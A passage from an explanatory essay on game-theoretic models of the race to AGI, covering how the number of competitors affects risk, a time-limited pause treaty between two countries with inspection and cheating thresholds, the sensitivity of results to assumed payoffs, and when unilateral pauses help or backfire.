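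Models differ on whether more competitors make a race more dangerous. In Gan's model, the risk is 53 percent with two laboratories, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four. In this version, each laboratory has its own computing power, and the hazard at a given research share does not depend on the number of laboratories. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead divides a fixed pool of resources among the firms, each of which splits its part between speed and safety. With more firms, more of the pool goes to speed. The paper also identifies a critical market size above which firms race even though reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) has a negative expected value for them. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but whether this makes the outcome safer or more dangerous depends on whether the market is above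 or below the critical size.

### A treaty with a time limit

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses the same technology in a model of a treaty between two countries. The follower is six months behind the leader and makes most of its progress by copying. Copying slows as the gap closes, so if the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up.

Suppose that both countries agree to pause for 36 months while they continue safety research. Each gets 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it advances secretly and the other doesn't respond in time, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and monitoring changes it. A country that cheats and gets caught in time ends up in a race, with a payoff of 1.0. If inspectors make m discoveries a month on average and the other country has w months to respond, cheating goes unpunished with probability exp(−mw).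 Complying is at least as good as cheating if

2.5 ≥ 1.0 + (3.2 − 1.0) exp(−mw), that is, mw ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) ≈ 0.383

So a 32 percent chance of detection in time is enough to deter cheating. But monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27m, and neither will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 it gains over a race, so m can't exceed 0.056 discoveries a month. Both conditions can hold only if the countries have at least 6.89 months to respond.

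A follower that started a secret program at the beginning of the pause would need 12 months to catch up. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the follower would need only 8.6 months if it started after one year and 5.7 months after two. The catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9, and after that monitoring would cost more than the agreement is worth to either side. Both countries therefore prefer the pause at the start but would refuse to continue it halfway through, even though the visible gap between them has not changed.

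The agreement stays worthwhile until month 31.8, close to its planned end, if monitoring costs half as much, but the countries never sign if it costs twice as much. A verified commitment that the follower will match the leader's safety research makes cooperation more valuable and extends it to month 25.5. Countries that are more evenly matched have less time, because a follower with as much computing power as the leader relies less on copying. If it were six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months, so the two would never sign at the original cost of monitoring.

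Gan treats each review date as a separate game. Two governments that foresaw the end of the agreement at month 18.9 might prepare for it earlier, or renegotiate, and the model doesn't cover either possibility.

### The inputs that a game adds

A game-theoretic model needs everything that a planner's model needs. It also needs a separate objective for each player, each player's beliefs about the others, and a way to choose among equilibria, and few of these inputs come from data.

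The payoffs in the treaty example come from a formula in which a country's survival is worth 1 and control over the future is worth 4. Gan writes that neither number is based on evidence. If control is worth 6, cheating becomes more tempting and the agreement lasts only until about month 12. If it is worth 3, the agreement lasts until about month 30. The assumed risks affect the result even more. The payoffs use a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if both countries pause and 40 percent if both race, while the takeoff model gives 2.3 percent and 80 percent. With the model's figures, the leader would rather let the follower cheat than restart such a dangerous race. Its threat to race is therefore not credible until 6.1 months of safety research have made a race more survivable, and the agreement then works only until month 10.4.

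*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, lets readers set their own chance of doom and other inputs with sliders. This shows how the result depends on the inputs more openly than a single payoff table does, because changing one input can change the type of game. In the two-laboratory example, this happens when the loss from catastrophe exceeds 350.

Even complete agreement on payoffs may not determine what will happen. In Gan's treaty game, mutual racing remains an equilibrium however good the monitoring is, so the model shows that cooperation can occur, but not that it will. In the middle range of *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, there is no mathematical reason to expect one equilibrium over the other, so an author who predicts the safe one is adding an assumption about what the firms expect. Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin proved in 1986 that when patient players repeat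 a game without end, almost any outcome that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself is an equilibrium, under a mild technical condition. This "folk theorem" resembles the results on finding an objective that produces a given answer. It is less relevant to a launch that happens only once, but it applies to the long period of pacing, inspection and retaliation that might come first.

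### Pauses that backfire and the use of a benchmark

A planner's solution can do harm if only some players follow it. The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster made the general argument in their 1956 theory of second best. If one condition for an optimum cannot be met, meeting the others may make matters worse. Bostrom appeals to this theory when he warns about badly run pauses.

In the two-laboratory example, if A waits and B launches, the risk is still 20 percent and A has only given up the prize. If B is less careful, so that its system carries a 30 percent risk and A's carries 20 percent, A raises the overall risk by waiting, from 25 percent (the average when both launch) to 30 percent.

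In a more detailed case from Gan's treaty paper, a ceiling on the leader's monthly hazard lowers the risk from the leader's own program from 75 to 65 percent. With an unrestrained follower, the same ceiling raises the risk to the world from 80 to 97 percent, because the leader slows down most near the end, when both countries have very dangerous systems. The common rule from the race among companies does no better. At a research share of 0.06 percent, the follower overtakes the leader after about 14 months.

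Second-best reasoning doesn't create a presumption against pauses, though. In the same model, a 12-month pause by the leader alone, with the spare computing power going into safety research, lowers the risk to the world from 80 to 29 percent. That result assumes that the first country to finish makes the other's program harmless. If both programs run to completion, the same pause only lowers the risk from 99 to 94 percent. Anyone who claims that a particular pause would backfire, like anyone who defends it, has to specify what the rival does next and when the danger ends.

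Economists use the planner's optimum as a benchmark, which is useful even if no planner exists to carry it out. The difference in payoff between the optimum and the equilibrium measures the value of coordination. In the first two-laboratory game, this difference is 30 for the pair, so an enforcement scheme is worth having if it uses up less than 30. In the treaty game, each country gains 1.5 from cooperation, so it will accept inspections only if they use up no more than that gain.

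The benchmark still depends on whose benefits the planner counts. Tan's planner adds up the losses of two players and leaves out the rest of the world. The common rule in Gan's race maximizes the joint payoff of the laboratories and ignores their customers and everyone else. Even so, this rule gives nearly the same result as counting the remaining life-years of everyone now alive. People die at about 0.2 percent a month in Bostrom's model, so a planner who counted those life-years would accept a month's delay if it reduced the hazard by roughly that much. The laboratories' common rule requires a reduction of 0.25 percent. With Gan's technology, both planners would take almost six years or more over the takeoff, and both thresholds are far below the 8.25 percent at which racing laboratories stop. A planner who cared only about humanity's long-run survival would go slower still. The ideal pace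 differs among these objectives, but the race is much too fast under all of them if safety research is about as productive as Gan assumes.

A large gap also does not show that an agreement can close it. When Gan allows a common rule to delay the takeoff by at most 12 months, to limit the opening for a foreign rival, the best such rule leaves a 47 percent risk instead of 6 percent. If the follower races, the constant research share that most improves the world's chance of survival while keeping the leader ahead leaves a 57 percent risk. For a government deciding how much to spend on coordination, the gap between the race and agreements of this kind is a better guide than the gap between the race and a planner who controls everyone.
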